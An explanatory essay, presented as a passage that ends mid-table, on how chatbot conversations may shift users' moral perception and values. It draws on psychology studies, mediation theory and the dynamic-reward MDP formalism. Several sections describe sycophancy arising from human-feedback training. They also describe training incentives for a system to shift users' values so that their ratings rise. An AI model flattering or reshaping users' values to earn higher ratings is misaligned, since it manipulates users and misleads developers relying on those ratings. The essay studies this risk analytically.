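# How Conversational AI Changes Its Users' Moral Perceptions

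## Moral perception, chatbots and the values they are trained to fit

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them for coding and homework, and also ask them how to treat a partner, a parent or a colleague. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study how such conversations affect a user's moral outlook, meaning what the person notices, how they judge and what they prioritize. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, so a chatbot that changes its users' values may also change the standard its developers hold it to. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company, which makes ChatGPT, but that figure doesn't show how many of them ask about right and wrong.

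*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) begins with an ordinary case. Someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner would rather stay where they are. They ask a chatbot what to consider. It sets out considerations on both sides and leaves the choice to them, without recommending anything. Still, it might give four sentences to salary and promotion and one to the relationship, and any answer of readable length leaves most considerations out. In an experiment, the researchers gave three commercial models this role, instructing them to act as a "thinking partner" that must never recommend an action or settle the dilemma.

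### What a conversation can change

Before asking a chatbot, Ana, the person with the job offer, saw her partner's reluctance as a practical obstacle. Afterwards she notices that he would be leaving a place he loves. This is a change in her moral perception, which is what a person notices as morally relevant in a situation before reaching an explicit verdict. If she then concludes that accepting the job without his agreement would be wrong, she has made a moral judgement, a verdict that a particular act is right, wrong or permissible. Her value priorities are the relative importance she gives to different values, here achievement and care for someone close. They are more general, and she will carry them into her next decision, which may have nothing to do with jobs. Her behaviour is what she does about the contract.

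Moral perception, judgement and priorities can change separately. Ana may see her partner's loss vividly and still judge that she is free to go. She may reverse her verdict without changing her priorities, because she learns that his employer has an office in the new city. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions with the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead that person to believe, wrongly, that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead press on them the view that economic need outranks the environment, leaving them with the right facts but a value judgement that is no longer their own. Or it might draft a public comment for them that fails to express what they think. An experimenter who records only whether the person supports the project cannot tell a changed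 belief about the facts from a changed value.

People's moral judgments also change without a chatbot's influence. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Six to eight days later, the same people judged the same dilemmas with only the characters' names altered. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed. About half of those changes stayed on the same side of the scale, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or back, ranging from 8% for the most stable dilemma to 20% for the least. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly and 0 that they were no help in predicting them.

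Dilemmas about killing one person to save five may be a reasonable guide to how stable everyday moral opinion is. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to general moral statements were about as stable as their answers to the dilemmas. He also found that people changing their minds for a reason could not easily explain the movement in their answers, much of which looks like noise.

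Moral judgements vary from week to week, but that does not mean they are easy to influence. Psychologists used to think that small doses of disgust or cleanliness could shift moral verdicts, and Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, admits that he believed it too. He lists the effects that later failed to replicate: washing one's hands, drinking something disgusting, and standing near a hand sanitizer. These irrelevant features of the surroundings do not seem to move judgements in any particular direction. A chatbot's answer, however, contains relevant considerations, and people do sometimes revise a moral belief when they meet a good argument against it. Neither body of work is enough to predict what a conversation will do.

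Value priorities change more slowly, at least in one sense. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, which vary with context and best predict the choice made at that moment. They also cite a review that found small to medium effects across 25 experiments designed to change people's reported priorities, and one 30-minute exercise whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

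Behaviour is the hardest to infer from the rest. *When Friends’ and Society’s Expectations Collide* (2016) followed students through four years of college and found that moral obligations and moral decisions were each fairly stable, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.53 between the first year and the last. But obligations and decisions correlated at only 0.41 in the first year, and first-year obligations barely correlated with final-year decisions (0.14). A chatbot may therefore change what Ana thinks she ought to do without changing what she does.

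None of these studies measures how stable moral perception is, and they could hardly do so with written dilemmas. People use moral perception to pick out the relevant facts in a situation, but the writer of a dilemma has already done this for them.

### Seeing a situation before choosing in it

The idea that this earlier step matters morally owes much to the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. The mother finds her daughter-in-law common, noisy and juvenile, but behaves impeccably throughout. Over time, she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and fresh. Murdoch claims that the mother has done something morally important, even though she has made no decision and her outward behaviour hasn't changed. In Murdoch's view,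 choices mostly follow from how a person has already learned to see.

The philosopher Lawrence Blum, who developed the theme in the 1990s, gives a simpler example. Two passengers sit on a subway train while a woman stands near them with full shopping bags. One passenger notices that she is uncomfortable. The other sees her only as someone standing there. The question of whether to offer his seat never comes up for him, so he hasn't reasoned badly about it.

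Philosophers dispute whether this is literally perception or a quick, unspoken kind of judgement. Either way, Ana cannot weigh a consideration that never comes to mind, and she has asked for help with noticing what matters. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, every conversation opened with a fixed message ending "what are the main things worth weighing here?" The participants therefore received a first list of what mattered from the model and then reasoned from it.

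Other technologies also have this kind of influence. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue that no large-scale technology is value neutral, because each makes some outcomes more likely and others less. Philosophers of technology call it mediation when an artifact helps shape how people perceive the world and act in it. Chatbots are different because their makers also train them to fit what people value.

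### How developers make an assistant

The first stage is pre-training. Developers adjust a large language model, a program that predicts the next word or piece of a word, using an enormous body of text until its predictions are good. The model can then continue almost any kind of writing, including sermons and advice columns, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully.

To train a chatbot to fit human preferences, developers first collect ratings from people. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Nobody can rate every answer a chatbot might give, so the developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual set-up, if answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point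 lead gives about 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

Sharma and colleagues describe how developers now often supplement raters' choices with training text generated from written principles, set out in documents called model specifications or constitutions. Human feedback remains central, but it has known weaknesses. It can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than is warranted. Most collections of ratings also capture what people like in the moment, which may differ from what serves them over years.

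An AI system's alignment target is whatever it is trained or designed to conform to. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace the worry about getting this target right to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who build a machine they cannot effectively interfere with need to be certain that they have given it the purpose "which we really desire". Wiener's wording implies that this desire already exists and that the engineer's task is to record it correctly.

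"What users value" enters the modern training target in several ways. Raters express their values when they prefer one answer to another, and raters may themselves use chatbots. Users express theirs when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, if the developer uses those clicks in training. Users can't alter written principles by chatting, but a principle such as "respect the user's own values" has no fixed content until somebody finds out what those values are, so users' values still affect the target. Researchers who try to measure moral preferences directly, in order to build them into AI systems, face a similar difficulty. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* criticises their methods for almost always surveying people only once, although moral judgements can change.

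Suppose Ana uses the chatbot for a year. At first she prefers answers that give her partner's interests as much room as her career, but the chatbot's answers give slightly more room to her career. She gradually comes to weigh things the same way, and by the end of the year she rates those answers highest. Her ratings have gone up, so to a developer the system appears to fit its users better than before. The ratings would also have gone up if the developer had improved the system to suit the values Ana started with. If conversations change users, later ratings partly measure the system's own effect, and the ratings alone cannot show how large that part is. Formal models of changing preferences describe what training rewards under these conditions.

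Early evidence suggests that user satisfaction is a poor indicator of whether a system is leading people astray. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated, and assessed their disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. This is a correlation among users who chose to leave a rating, and the researchers acknowledge that it may reflect a real wish to defer. In the thinking-partner experiment, Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate the model on seven measures, including trust, likeability and the quality of its answers. Together the ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in how far participants' priorities moved, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.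 Neither result shows that a training loop is at work.

### How to read the experiments

To know whether a conversation changed Ana, we would have to compare her with how she would have been on the same day without it. That is impossible, so experimenters compare groups instead. The study by Rahman and colleagues is a convenient example because it has most of the standard parts of such an experiment.

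The researchers recruited 200 American adults for a study with three rounds. In each round, people read a real dilemma, wrote advice to the person facing it, and filled in a questionnaire about their values. In the second round, 150 of them first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The other 50, the control group, first read a fixed AI-written list of considerations on the same screen and could not reply. The researchers assigned people to groups at random.

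The researchers needed a control group because people's answers changed somewhat between rounds even when they had talked to no one, as the retest studies would suggest. They subtracted the control group's change from the change in each chatting group. For ChatGPT, this left a shift of 0.429 points toward personal rather than social values, on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 6.

To judge whether 0.429 is a large difference, researchers convert it into an effect size. The common version, Cohen's d, is a difference between averages divided by the spread of the scores. The standard deviation in the first round, before anyone had interacted with an AI, was 0.837, and 0.429 divided by 0.837 is 0.51. (Strictly, this is Glass's d, which differs from Cohen's in which spread it uses.) By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.51 would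 move a person from the middle of the group to about the 70th percentile. The value of d also depends on who is in the sample, so the same 0.429 points would give a larger d among people whose scores were more alike to begin with.

The researchers also preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plan before running it. Someone who measures a dozen outcomes and picks one afterwards will usually find something that looks like an effect. Preregistration makes such picking visible, but it doesn't fix a bad measure or an unsuitable control group.

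The third round was a follow-up to test whether the effect persisted. Everyone advised on a new dilemma with no AI present, and the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.062 and +0.083 points, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small lasting effect. Half the participants finished the whole session in under 29 minutes, so the follow-up came minutes after a single conversation, whereas Ana, in the example, had a year of conversations.

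## Philosophy: how tools and talking machines shape what people see as moral

A questionnaire can show that Ana's priorities changed after she talked to a chatbot, but not how the software altered what she notices. Philosophers of technology have worked on that question for decades, mostly by studying objects such as glasses, thermometers and hospital scanners. Their answer, mediation theory, grew out of phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people experience the world. The American philosopher Don Ihde called his version postphenomenology. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, explains that the prefix marks a break with earlier phenomenologists, who hoped to get behind science to a more authentic experience of things. Ihde doubted that such an experience always exists. For example, a radio telescope detects radiation that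 people can't see, so astronomers see it only in the images the instrument produces.

### Ihde's four relations

Ihde asks where technology belongs in the chain human–technology–world. In an embodiment relation, it belongs with the person. Someone wearing glasses looks through them and soon stops noticing them, and someone using a cane feels the kerb at its tip rather than in the palm. *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material* (2021) represents this as (I–technology) → world, with brackets around the two parts that work as a unit. In a hermeneutic, or interpretive, relation, the technology is grouped with the world instead, giving I → (technology–world). A person who has learned to read a thermometer can see −5 and know that it is cold outside without feeling it.

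In an alterity relation, the person deals with the technology itself, much as they would with another party. *Alexa, who am I?* (Kudina, 2021) gives the example of a cash machine. Its example of the last type, the background relation, is Wi-Fi, which people depend on all day and notice only when it fails.

Each of these relations makes some things more noticeable and others less so. The thermometer shows the exact temperature but not the wind. Ihde also insisted that no technology has a single fixed use or meaning, a property he called multistability. Chatbots are unusually multistable because one program can enter all four relations in an afternoon. A person may write through it as they would through a pen, read its summary of a long message from their sister, ask it for advice about her, and have it sort their email without thinking about it.

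### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, applied Ihde's scheme to ethics. He argues that people make decisions based on how a situation appears to them, so a device that shapes how it appears plays a part in the decision, whatever its makers intended. His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy.

When he wrote, Dutch couples could have two routine scans. The first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks, dated the pregnancy and estimated the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of a fold at the back of the fetus's neck. The second, at 20 weeks, checked for physical defects. Its timing mattered because Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the 24th week.

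A scanner sends out sound and turns the echoes into a picture, so the parents stand in a hermeneutic relation to the fetus. Verbeek points out that an 11-week fetus looks about as big as a newborn on the screen. The mother's body is missing, and the fetus seems to float in empty space. Parents may also learn the sex and start using a name. All this encourages them to see a separate person where they might otherwise have thought of a pregnancy.

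They also see the fetus as a possible patient. Software measures it and converts the measurements into risks of particular diseases. If the scan reveals a defect while abortion is still legal, a condition that parents would once have discovered at birth becomes something they could have prevented.

The parents now have to decide whether to have the scan and, if the result is bad, what to do about it. Refusing the scan is also a decision, and one they may have to defend in a society where most couples accept. Verbeek describes this as a change from expecting a child to choosing one. Even a couple who only want to know the due date will find it hard not to study the practitioner's face for signs of what the neck measurement shows.

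Verbeek claims that an ultrasound scan makes expectant parents people who must decide about the pregnancy, which is a claim about moral perception. Seeing the fetus as a separate person may make abortion harder, while early warning of a medical problem may make it more likely. Two couples may both see the fetus as a patient and still reach opposite decisions.

Much of this is interpretation that draws on ethnographic studies of pregnant women and their doctors. The evidence is weaker for Verbeek's claims about behaviour. He cites a newspaper for the claim that the 20-week scan appears to have increased abortions for milder defects such as a harelip. He also notes that the neck measurement gives only a probability, and that the test that gives certainty carried a miscarriage risk of about 1 in 250. Because many parents took that test, he infers that ruling out Down's syndrome mattered more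 to them than the risk of losing a healthy child. He may be right, but we can't tell from their behaviour alone, because they may also have misjudged the risk or simply followed the clinic's routine.

### When the value itself changes

In the ultrasound case, the parents' values could stay the same. They might have wanted to prevent suffering all along, and the scan gave them a new situation in which to apply that wish. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, argues that technologies also affect what values mean, which she calls value dynamism. A new device may make an unspoken understanding of a value explicit and confirm it. It may also shift the emphasis, or lead people to challenge the usual definition and try another.

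Her best-known example is Google Glass, glasses with a small display and a camera, which Google began selling to early users in 2013. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied online discussions of the device to see how people gave new meanings to privacy. A stranger who raises a phone to film a café gives everyone there a chance to object, but a man wearing Glass might be filming or reading his email. A customer who dislikes this can't simply say that she wants to be unobserved, because she has chosen to sit where people can see her. She has to work out what she is entitled to in a public place, which she may never have had to put into words before.

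Kudina and Verbeek wanted to ease a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it is too entrenched to change easily. Value dynamism makes the problem worse, because the values people would use to assess the technology may shift along with it. Developers who train a chatbot to fit its users' values face the same difficulty. As a modest remedy, Kudina and Verbeek propose watching people argue about a device while it is still new. Online comments are a reasonable source for this because they show what different people mean by privacy, though not how many people hold each meaning or whether anyone cares about privacy more than before.

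### The hermeneutic lemniscate

Kudina thought that neither Ihde nor the older philosophy of interpretation explained how a changed world in turn affects the person. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer had described understanding as a circle, in which a reader brings expectations to a book, revises them while reading, and brings the revised expectations to the next book. Gadamer's circle doesn't include a device. Ihde's chain does, but it runs only from the person to the world.

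Kudina joins the two in a figure she calls the hermeneutic lemniscate, after the sideways figure of eight (∞). The person is at one end, the world at the other, and the technology where the lines cross. Her example is someone asking a smart speaker for the local news. The person has some idea of what the speaker can do and phrases the request so that the speaker will process it correctly. The speaker combines the request with its default settings, its location and the stations available. A news item comes back from the world with its own slant, and the listener hears it in the voice and manner that the designers chose. The listener's interpretation of the news and of the speaker then influences the next request. Kudina says that an analyst may begin anywhere on the figure, and that any meaning it produces is provisional.

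Kudina's moral example is the assistant's voice. Most voice assistants spoke with a female voice by default, and when a journalist tested them with sexual insults in 2017, they tended to reply with playful evasions. Kudina cites a UNESCO report arguing that such designs spread the idea of women as obliging servants. On the lemniscate, a culture's expectations about women influence which voice designers choose. The habits people form while living with that voice at home may then strengthen those expectations.

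The word "may" is needed in that last step because Kudina also reports a study in which adults who barked orders at their assistants did not become ruder to people. Researchers worried more about children, whose manners are less settled, and in 2018 Amazon piloted a children's version of its speaker that encouraged "please" and "thank you". Non-native speakers of English gave clearer signs of change. They often blamed their own speech for the device's mistakes and planned their sentences to suit it. So the loop seems to close only for some people and some habits, and the figure doesn't show which.

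Users also resist being listened to. Some owners unplug their speakers for part of the day, and one group of designers built a cover that plays white noise into the microphone until the owner says a word they have chosen. *Alexa, define empowerment*, by Kudina and Coeckelbergh, draws on Kudina's 2019 interviews with eight voice assistant users in the United States, aged 19 to 62. One woman heard her smart speaker read a news story about a smart speaker that had recorded a conversation in somebody's home. Another, whose family owned five of the devices, reasoned that nothing they said at home was worth overhearing. For these users, privacy had become largely a question of knowing what the machine was doing, though eight interviews cannot show how common this view is.

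### Six mechanisms and one quarrel

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, classify the kinds of change that the lemniscate traces but does not distinguish. They define moral change as a change in what people consider good or right and in how they act on it, and they leave open whether what is truly right ever changes. They describe six mechanisms in three domains: how people make decisions, relate to each other, and perceive situations.

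Suppose Tom cancels on his friend Leila for the third time, this time on the evening of her birthday, and they exchange angry messages. At midnight she pastes the messages into a chatbot and asks whether she is overreacting. It replies that Tom has repeatedly ignored her boundaries and that her feelings are valid, and offers to draft a message setting out what she expects from him in future.

The first two mechanisms concern Leila's decision. Technology changes people's options, usually by adding some. Mechanical ventilators allowed doctors to keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, which raised the question of whether it was acceptable to do so to preserve organs for donation. Leila can now send a message that she couldn't have written herself, which raises the question of whether it is all right to send a friend an apology or a reproach composed by a machine. Technology also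 changes how much risk or effort an option involves. Danaher and Sætra's example is contraception, which made sex outside marriage much less risky and, in time, much less shameful. For Leila, a well-phrased message now takes almost no effort, so she may make peace sooner. But an apology partly conveys that somebody took trouble over it, and if Tom suspects that she didn't, he may value it less and come to prize a clumsy apology more.

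Three mechanisms concern relationships. First, technology makes new relationships possible, as when Leila finds a confidant available at midnight. Danaher has argued elsewhere that relationships with machines can have the same kind of value as those with people, while Sætra considers love for a robot deficient because it rests on convenience and control rather than mutual respect. Technology also changes what people expect of one another. The washing machine was meant to save labour, but some historians think it mainly raised the standard of cleanliness. Similarly, if everyone has help with wording, friends may come to expect composed and considerate messages even at midnight. Leila would once have phoned her sister, who now no longer has to listen and so never gets the chance to mention that Tom's father is ill.

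Tools can also shift the balance of power between people. Car buyers gained bargaining power once they could compare prices online, and salespeople became more honest. After consulting a chatbot, Leila comes to the next conversation with an orderly case built from Tom's messages, while he has only his memory. Tom can restore the balance by consulting a chatbot himself, but neither of them has any say in how the company that trained the chatbot wants it to handle such quarrels.

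The sixth mechanism is perception. Technology supplies new information, models and metaphors. The mechanical clock, for example, encouraged people to picture the universe as a mechanism. After the exchange, Leila sees the third cancelled evening as part of a pattern of disregard, and she may remember earlier evenings differently. Sætra has also described a habit of seeing people as robot-like, which he calls robotomorphy. Someone who talks every night to a patient, tireless program may start to see a friend's bad temper as a malfunction.

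Danaher and Sætra admit that all the other mechanisms depend on perception in one sense, since an option has no effect if nobody notices it. The mechanisms also operate together in a single device. If an experimenter found that Leila thought differently about friendship after a month, that result alone would not show which of the six mechanisms was responsible.

### Concepts as a second step

Much of that reply's moral meaning came from the word "boundaries". In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) argue that Danaher and Sætra's scheme leaves out the role of concepts. Ventilators created a new physical condition, in which the heart beats but the brain does not function. That condition alone didn't determine what doctors were permitted to do. The concept of brain death gained acceptance after a Harvard committee's report in 1968, and it brought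 rules about when doctors could disconnect a patient or remove organs. Hopster and colleagues call concepts second-order mediators because the technology first changes options, relationships or perceptions, and a concept then gives the change its moral meaning.

A boundary is something its owner sets and others have a duty to respect, so once Leila describes the evening in those terms, Tom has wronged her. If the chatbot had called him unreliable, she would have had to decide whether to put up with a fault. If it had written about loyalty, she might have asked herself what she owed him. Concepts can also slow change, when people fit a new situation into an old category and carry on as before.

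Hopster and colleagues distinguish three versions of their claim. On the weak version, concepts often mediate moral change but don't have to. Leila might start answering Tom more slowly without thinking of it in moral terms, and that could still count as moral change. On the moderate version, which they find plausible without fully defending it, moral change requires people to apply a moral concept differently. On the strong version, the concept itself has to change, as "boundary" would if people began using it for any disappointed hope. The weak version is open to evidence, but no finding about chatbots could refute the moderate version, because it is partly a proposal about what to call a moral change.

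### What changes when the artifact talks

An ultrasound scanner produces a picture that parents, doctors, churches and courts then put into words, whereas a chatbot produces the words itself. This merges two steps in the scheme that Hopster and colleagues propose, because the same reply changes how Leila sees the evening and provides the concept she judges it by. With brain death, committees and critics had time after the ventilator was introduced to argue about what to call the new condition. Leila has no such interval, because she reads the description and the moral term in the same sentence.

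A chatbot also gives reasons, whereas a scanner gives parents no argument for seeing a patient. If Leila asks why Tom's behaviour counts as disregard, she will get an answer she can dispute. This gives her some influence over the process, which the parents in the clinic lacked. If the reasons are good, her change of mind looks much like one prompted by a wise friend. Mediation theory was built around devices that don't argue, so it offers little help in telling good reasons from bad ones.

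A chatbot also appears to be a partner. Ihde would class a conversation with it as an alterity relation, but Leila is also reading Tom through it, as she might read the weather through a thermometer. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, cite the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom's term "double mediation" for the way users of such systems perceive a world that the machine has already interpreted. Users may accept that interpretation more easily because the chatbot seems like a partner. Kudina reports earlier research in which adults trusted spoken interfaces more than written ones and disclosed more to them.

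*Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) argues that with language models, each interaction determines what the computer is for the time being, whether a calculator, a simulator, a collaborator or a messenger. Earlier postphenomenologists asked how a device reveals the world to its user, and this paper also asks what the device itself is. Leila might ask for a proofreader and find, six messages later, that she has been consulting a judge without having decided to.

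Longo and Kudina study people who asked a language model to describe them based on their past conversations. They find four overlapping movements. Users first enjoy feeling recognized, but then something in the description feels off. One blogger, Adam Chandler, wrote that his portrait "sounded like me without being about me." Users then correct the text or reinterpret it, and some post it online, where one Reddit user remarked that his flattering description would fit basically everyone on the site. Over time, these experiences give users expectations about how the model will respond and how to address it. Longo and Kudina offer this as a reply to writers who fear that algorithms will replace self-examination, since the users they describe actively examine both themselves and the machine.

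Longo and Kudina draw on blog posts, press articles, a Reddit thread and a few published reflections. People who accepted a model's description of them without question had little reason to write about it, so the cases are good evidence that users can resist such descriptions, but not that they usually do. Longo and Kudina themselves think that language models tend to promote a uniform picture of what a person should be.

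That uniformity matters beyond the individual user. Speakers of a language revise moral words such as "consent" or "boundary" by using them with one another, objecting, and trying again. If much of this conversation comes to pass through a few companies' models, those companies can influence the shared vocabulary in ways that the speakers don't control. This is the worry behind the phrase "linguistic domination". Philip Pettit and other political philosophers hold that one person dominates another if he can interfere with them at will, even if he never does. On that view, even a perfectly benevolent company could subject a community of speakers to linguistic domination if it could change how its model describes betrayal or duty and the community couldn't stop it.

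The leading voice assistants set a small precedent when they treated standard English as the norm and speakers with accents adjusted to them. Kudina and Coeckelbergh add that a system trained on internet text may take on the biases of that text and of the language most of it is written in. A Korean speaker who asks about a quarrel might then get an English-speaking therapist's idea of boundaries, in fluent Korean. Schoolteachers, priests and broadcasters also influenced vocabulary, but people kept inventing words that none of them approved of. An AI system's influence on vocabulary amounts to domination only if speakers have no practical way to contest the wording or go elsewhere, which will vary between countries and languages.

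### Objections and replies

Some critics think mediation theory is an old idea under a new name, though that wouldn't make it wrong. Danaher and Sætra call the core of Verbeek's analysis "not particularly novel" and find versions of it in Langdon Winner, who argued from the 1970s on that technologies can have politics. Winner's famous example was the low bridges on Long Island, which he said kept buses, and therefore people without cars, away from the public beaches. Historians have since disputed the story. A defender of Verbeek can answer that the bridge and the ultrasound scanner work differently. A low bridge stops a bus whatever the passengers think, while the scanner affects how parents understand the fetus and themselves. Verbeek's account of this effect is a real addition to Winner, and it is the part of the theory that applies to chatbots.

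A more damaging problem is that the theory predicts so little. If a scan can encourage abortion or discourage it, either result will seem to confirm the analysis. Multistability adds to the problem, because any surprising use of a device becomes one more of its possible meanings. Ihde, an ally of Verbeek, raised a version of this objection in a debate about Verbeek's 2011 book *Moralizing Technology*, which Selinger introduced in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. Ihde doubted that designers could ever foresee a technology's moral effects well enough to build good ones in. Verbeek agreed that the effects are unpredictable in principle, but thought designers could still make educated guesses. He likes to cite a couch whose velour hides a stitched pattern that emerges with wear, so that the owner will grow fond of the couch instead of throwing it out.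 A furniture company could test that prediction by counting discarded couches. In general, though, mediation theory is better at suggesting what to study than at predicting the results.

The sharpest exchange in Selinger's symposium was about agency. Verbeek had written that when someone is shot, the agency lies in the combination of gun and shooter, and that artifacts share in intentionality because they direct human experience. Martin Peterson replied that mountains do the same. The Matterhorn shapes new experiences for those who climb it, and its north face directs them to easier routes, but nobody concludes that it has a morally relevant form of intentionality. Ibo van de Poel accused Verbeek of a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that the parts of a thing share the properties of the whole. He observed that he can think, but it doesn't follow that his leg can. He also pointed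 out that laws and social structures matter morally and shape behaviour without being moral agents, and suggested treating technologies similarly.

Verbeek answered that he had never thought things were moral agents on their own, and that he didn't think humans were either. In his view, morality arises between humans and things. Peterson had suggested that artifacts differ from mountains in having a history of human intentions. Verbeek replied that ultrasound was not originally developed for medical diagnosis, let alone to change abortion practice, so nobody's intentions fully explain the responsibility that parents now have. He also denied that mediation excuses anyone, since people who understand an influence can take a stand towards it, which is what he means by freedom.

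Van de Poel seems to me to have the better of this, if "me" may stand for any reader who wants to study chatbots.

His comparison with laws is enough to show that a chatbot's wording matters morally, and it leaves responsibility with the people who train and deploy the system. Peterson's mountain objection is weaker against chatbots than against thermometers, because a company deliberately trains its chatbot to answer questions like Leila's in some ways rather than others.

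Critics also object that postphenomenologists study one person with one device and miss the power behind it. Longo and Kudina quote David Kaplan's warning that the approach risks being "naïve to power" if it ignores political economy and history. They reply that no user is isolated, because the model contains a whole culture's language, the user brings a shared history, and people test the results on one another in public. They also argue that revealing a system's code would not show its political meaning, since people can learn to judge and contest a system whose workings they never see, as drivers for ride-sharing companies have done with surge pricing.

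This shows that private conversations with a chatbot have a social side, but not who decides how the chatbot describes a quarrel, what the company gains from that choice, or who could make it choose differently. The ultrasound case shows why these questions are urgent. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws that require women to have a scan and be shown the images before ending a pregnancy, and argues that they force women into the role of moral spectators, responsible for what they see. Under these laws the state imposes a scan that the Dutch clinics only offered, hoping it will change what women do. Hopster and colleagues suggest adding institutions to their scheme as further second-order mediators, though they only sketch how this would work. For chatbots, the institutions would include the companies that write the models' principles and the regulators who may constrain them.

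### What would count as evidence

Mediation theory becomes testable once its defenders make predictions. An analyst could read a chatbot's replies to a hundred quarrels and write down which considerations its users will notice more afterwards and which they will notice less. If these predictions were no more accurate than those of someone unfamiliar with Ihde's work, the theory would seem only to describe changes after the fact.

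Studies should measure what people notice, which written dilemmas capture poorly. Researchers could have half the participants talk with a chatbot that writes about boundaries, and half with one that makes the same points in terms of reliability. A week later, with no chatbot present, they could show everyone a filmed scene between two friends and ask what stood out. If the two groups picked out different moments, that would support both Verbeek's claim about perception and the weak claim about concepts. If they picked out the same moments but named them differently, the chatbots would have changed their vocabulary but not their moral perception.

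Whether talking adds anything is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing a conversation with fixed text that has the same content. Rahman and colleagues came close to this comparison by having their control group read a fixed list. If a printed page had the same effect as a conversation, Verbeek could still say that the page mediates, but it would be harder to defend the claim that a chatbot has special influence because it appears as a partner.

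Records of ordinary conversations could test Longo and Kudina's account of the active user. The account would be supported if people often challenge a model's descriptions of their friends as well as of themselves, but it would describe only a minority of users if people mostly accept the first description and go on to ask for a draft.

Linguistic domination is harder to observe because it concerns what a company could do as well as what it does, but the influence it presupposes should be detectable. When a company updates its model, the model's wording changes for all its users at about the same time. Researchers could compare messages that these users write without AI help, before and after the update, with messages from people who use other systems. If a new moral term spread only among the updated model's users, the model would be the likely source. If it spread equally in both groups,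 the users and the model probably picked it up from the same culture.

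## Formal theory: what training rewards when a user's values can change

Mediation theory describes how a chatbot may change what its users see in a quarrel, but it gives no way to predict which answers training will favour once the users' ratings change too. Computer scientists can predict this, at least for very simplified models of users, by including users' values in the equations that describe training.

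### One fixed reward function

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of a system that acts step by step and collects a score. S is the set of possible states, or situations, and A is the set of actions the system can take. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the numerical score for that step. For a chatbot, the state might be the conversation so far and the action its next reply.

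A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over steps t = 0 to H − 1, where H, the horizon, is the number of steps that count.

The function R represents what the user wants, and it stays the same at every step, however a reply changes the user. The preference model serves as R in chatbot training, since developers keep it fixed while they train the assistant. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" in their place.

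### A reward function that moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process (MDP) with a set Θ of mental states the user can be in. Each state θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so a reply a may change both the state of the conversation, s, and the user's mental state, θ. They call the result a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP.

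They describe θ as a "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates a step, including beliefs and moods. They defined it this broadly because existing methods for learning rewards can't separate a person's preferences from the rest, so a change in θ need not be a change in values. For example, Leila's friend Tom cancelled on her birthday. If she learns that his father was in hospital that night, her θ changes, but her priorities may not.

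A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the user could reach. A policy influences the user if it changes the probability distribution over her paths through Θ, compared with what it would be if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence when every policy that is optimal under it influences the user. This definition includes side effects and doesn't require the system to intend any influence.

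### A quarrel in three steps

Suppose Leila starts out caring about repairing the friendship (state A) but can come to care about being vindicated (state B). At each of three steps, the chatbot can send a balanced reply or one that affirms her side. A balanced reply scores 6 in A and 3 in B. An affirming reply scores 4 in A and 9 in B. After an affirming reply in A, she moves to B and stays there.

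To add up these scores, a developer has to decide which version of Leila's values to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, four of which differ only in the θ used to score each step.

| Objective | Whose values judge step t | Always balanced | Always affirming |
|---|---|---|---|
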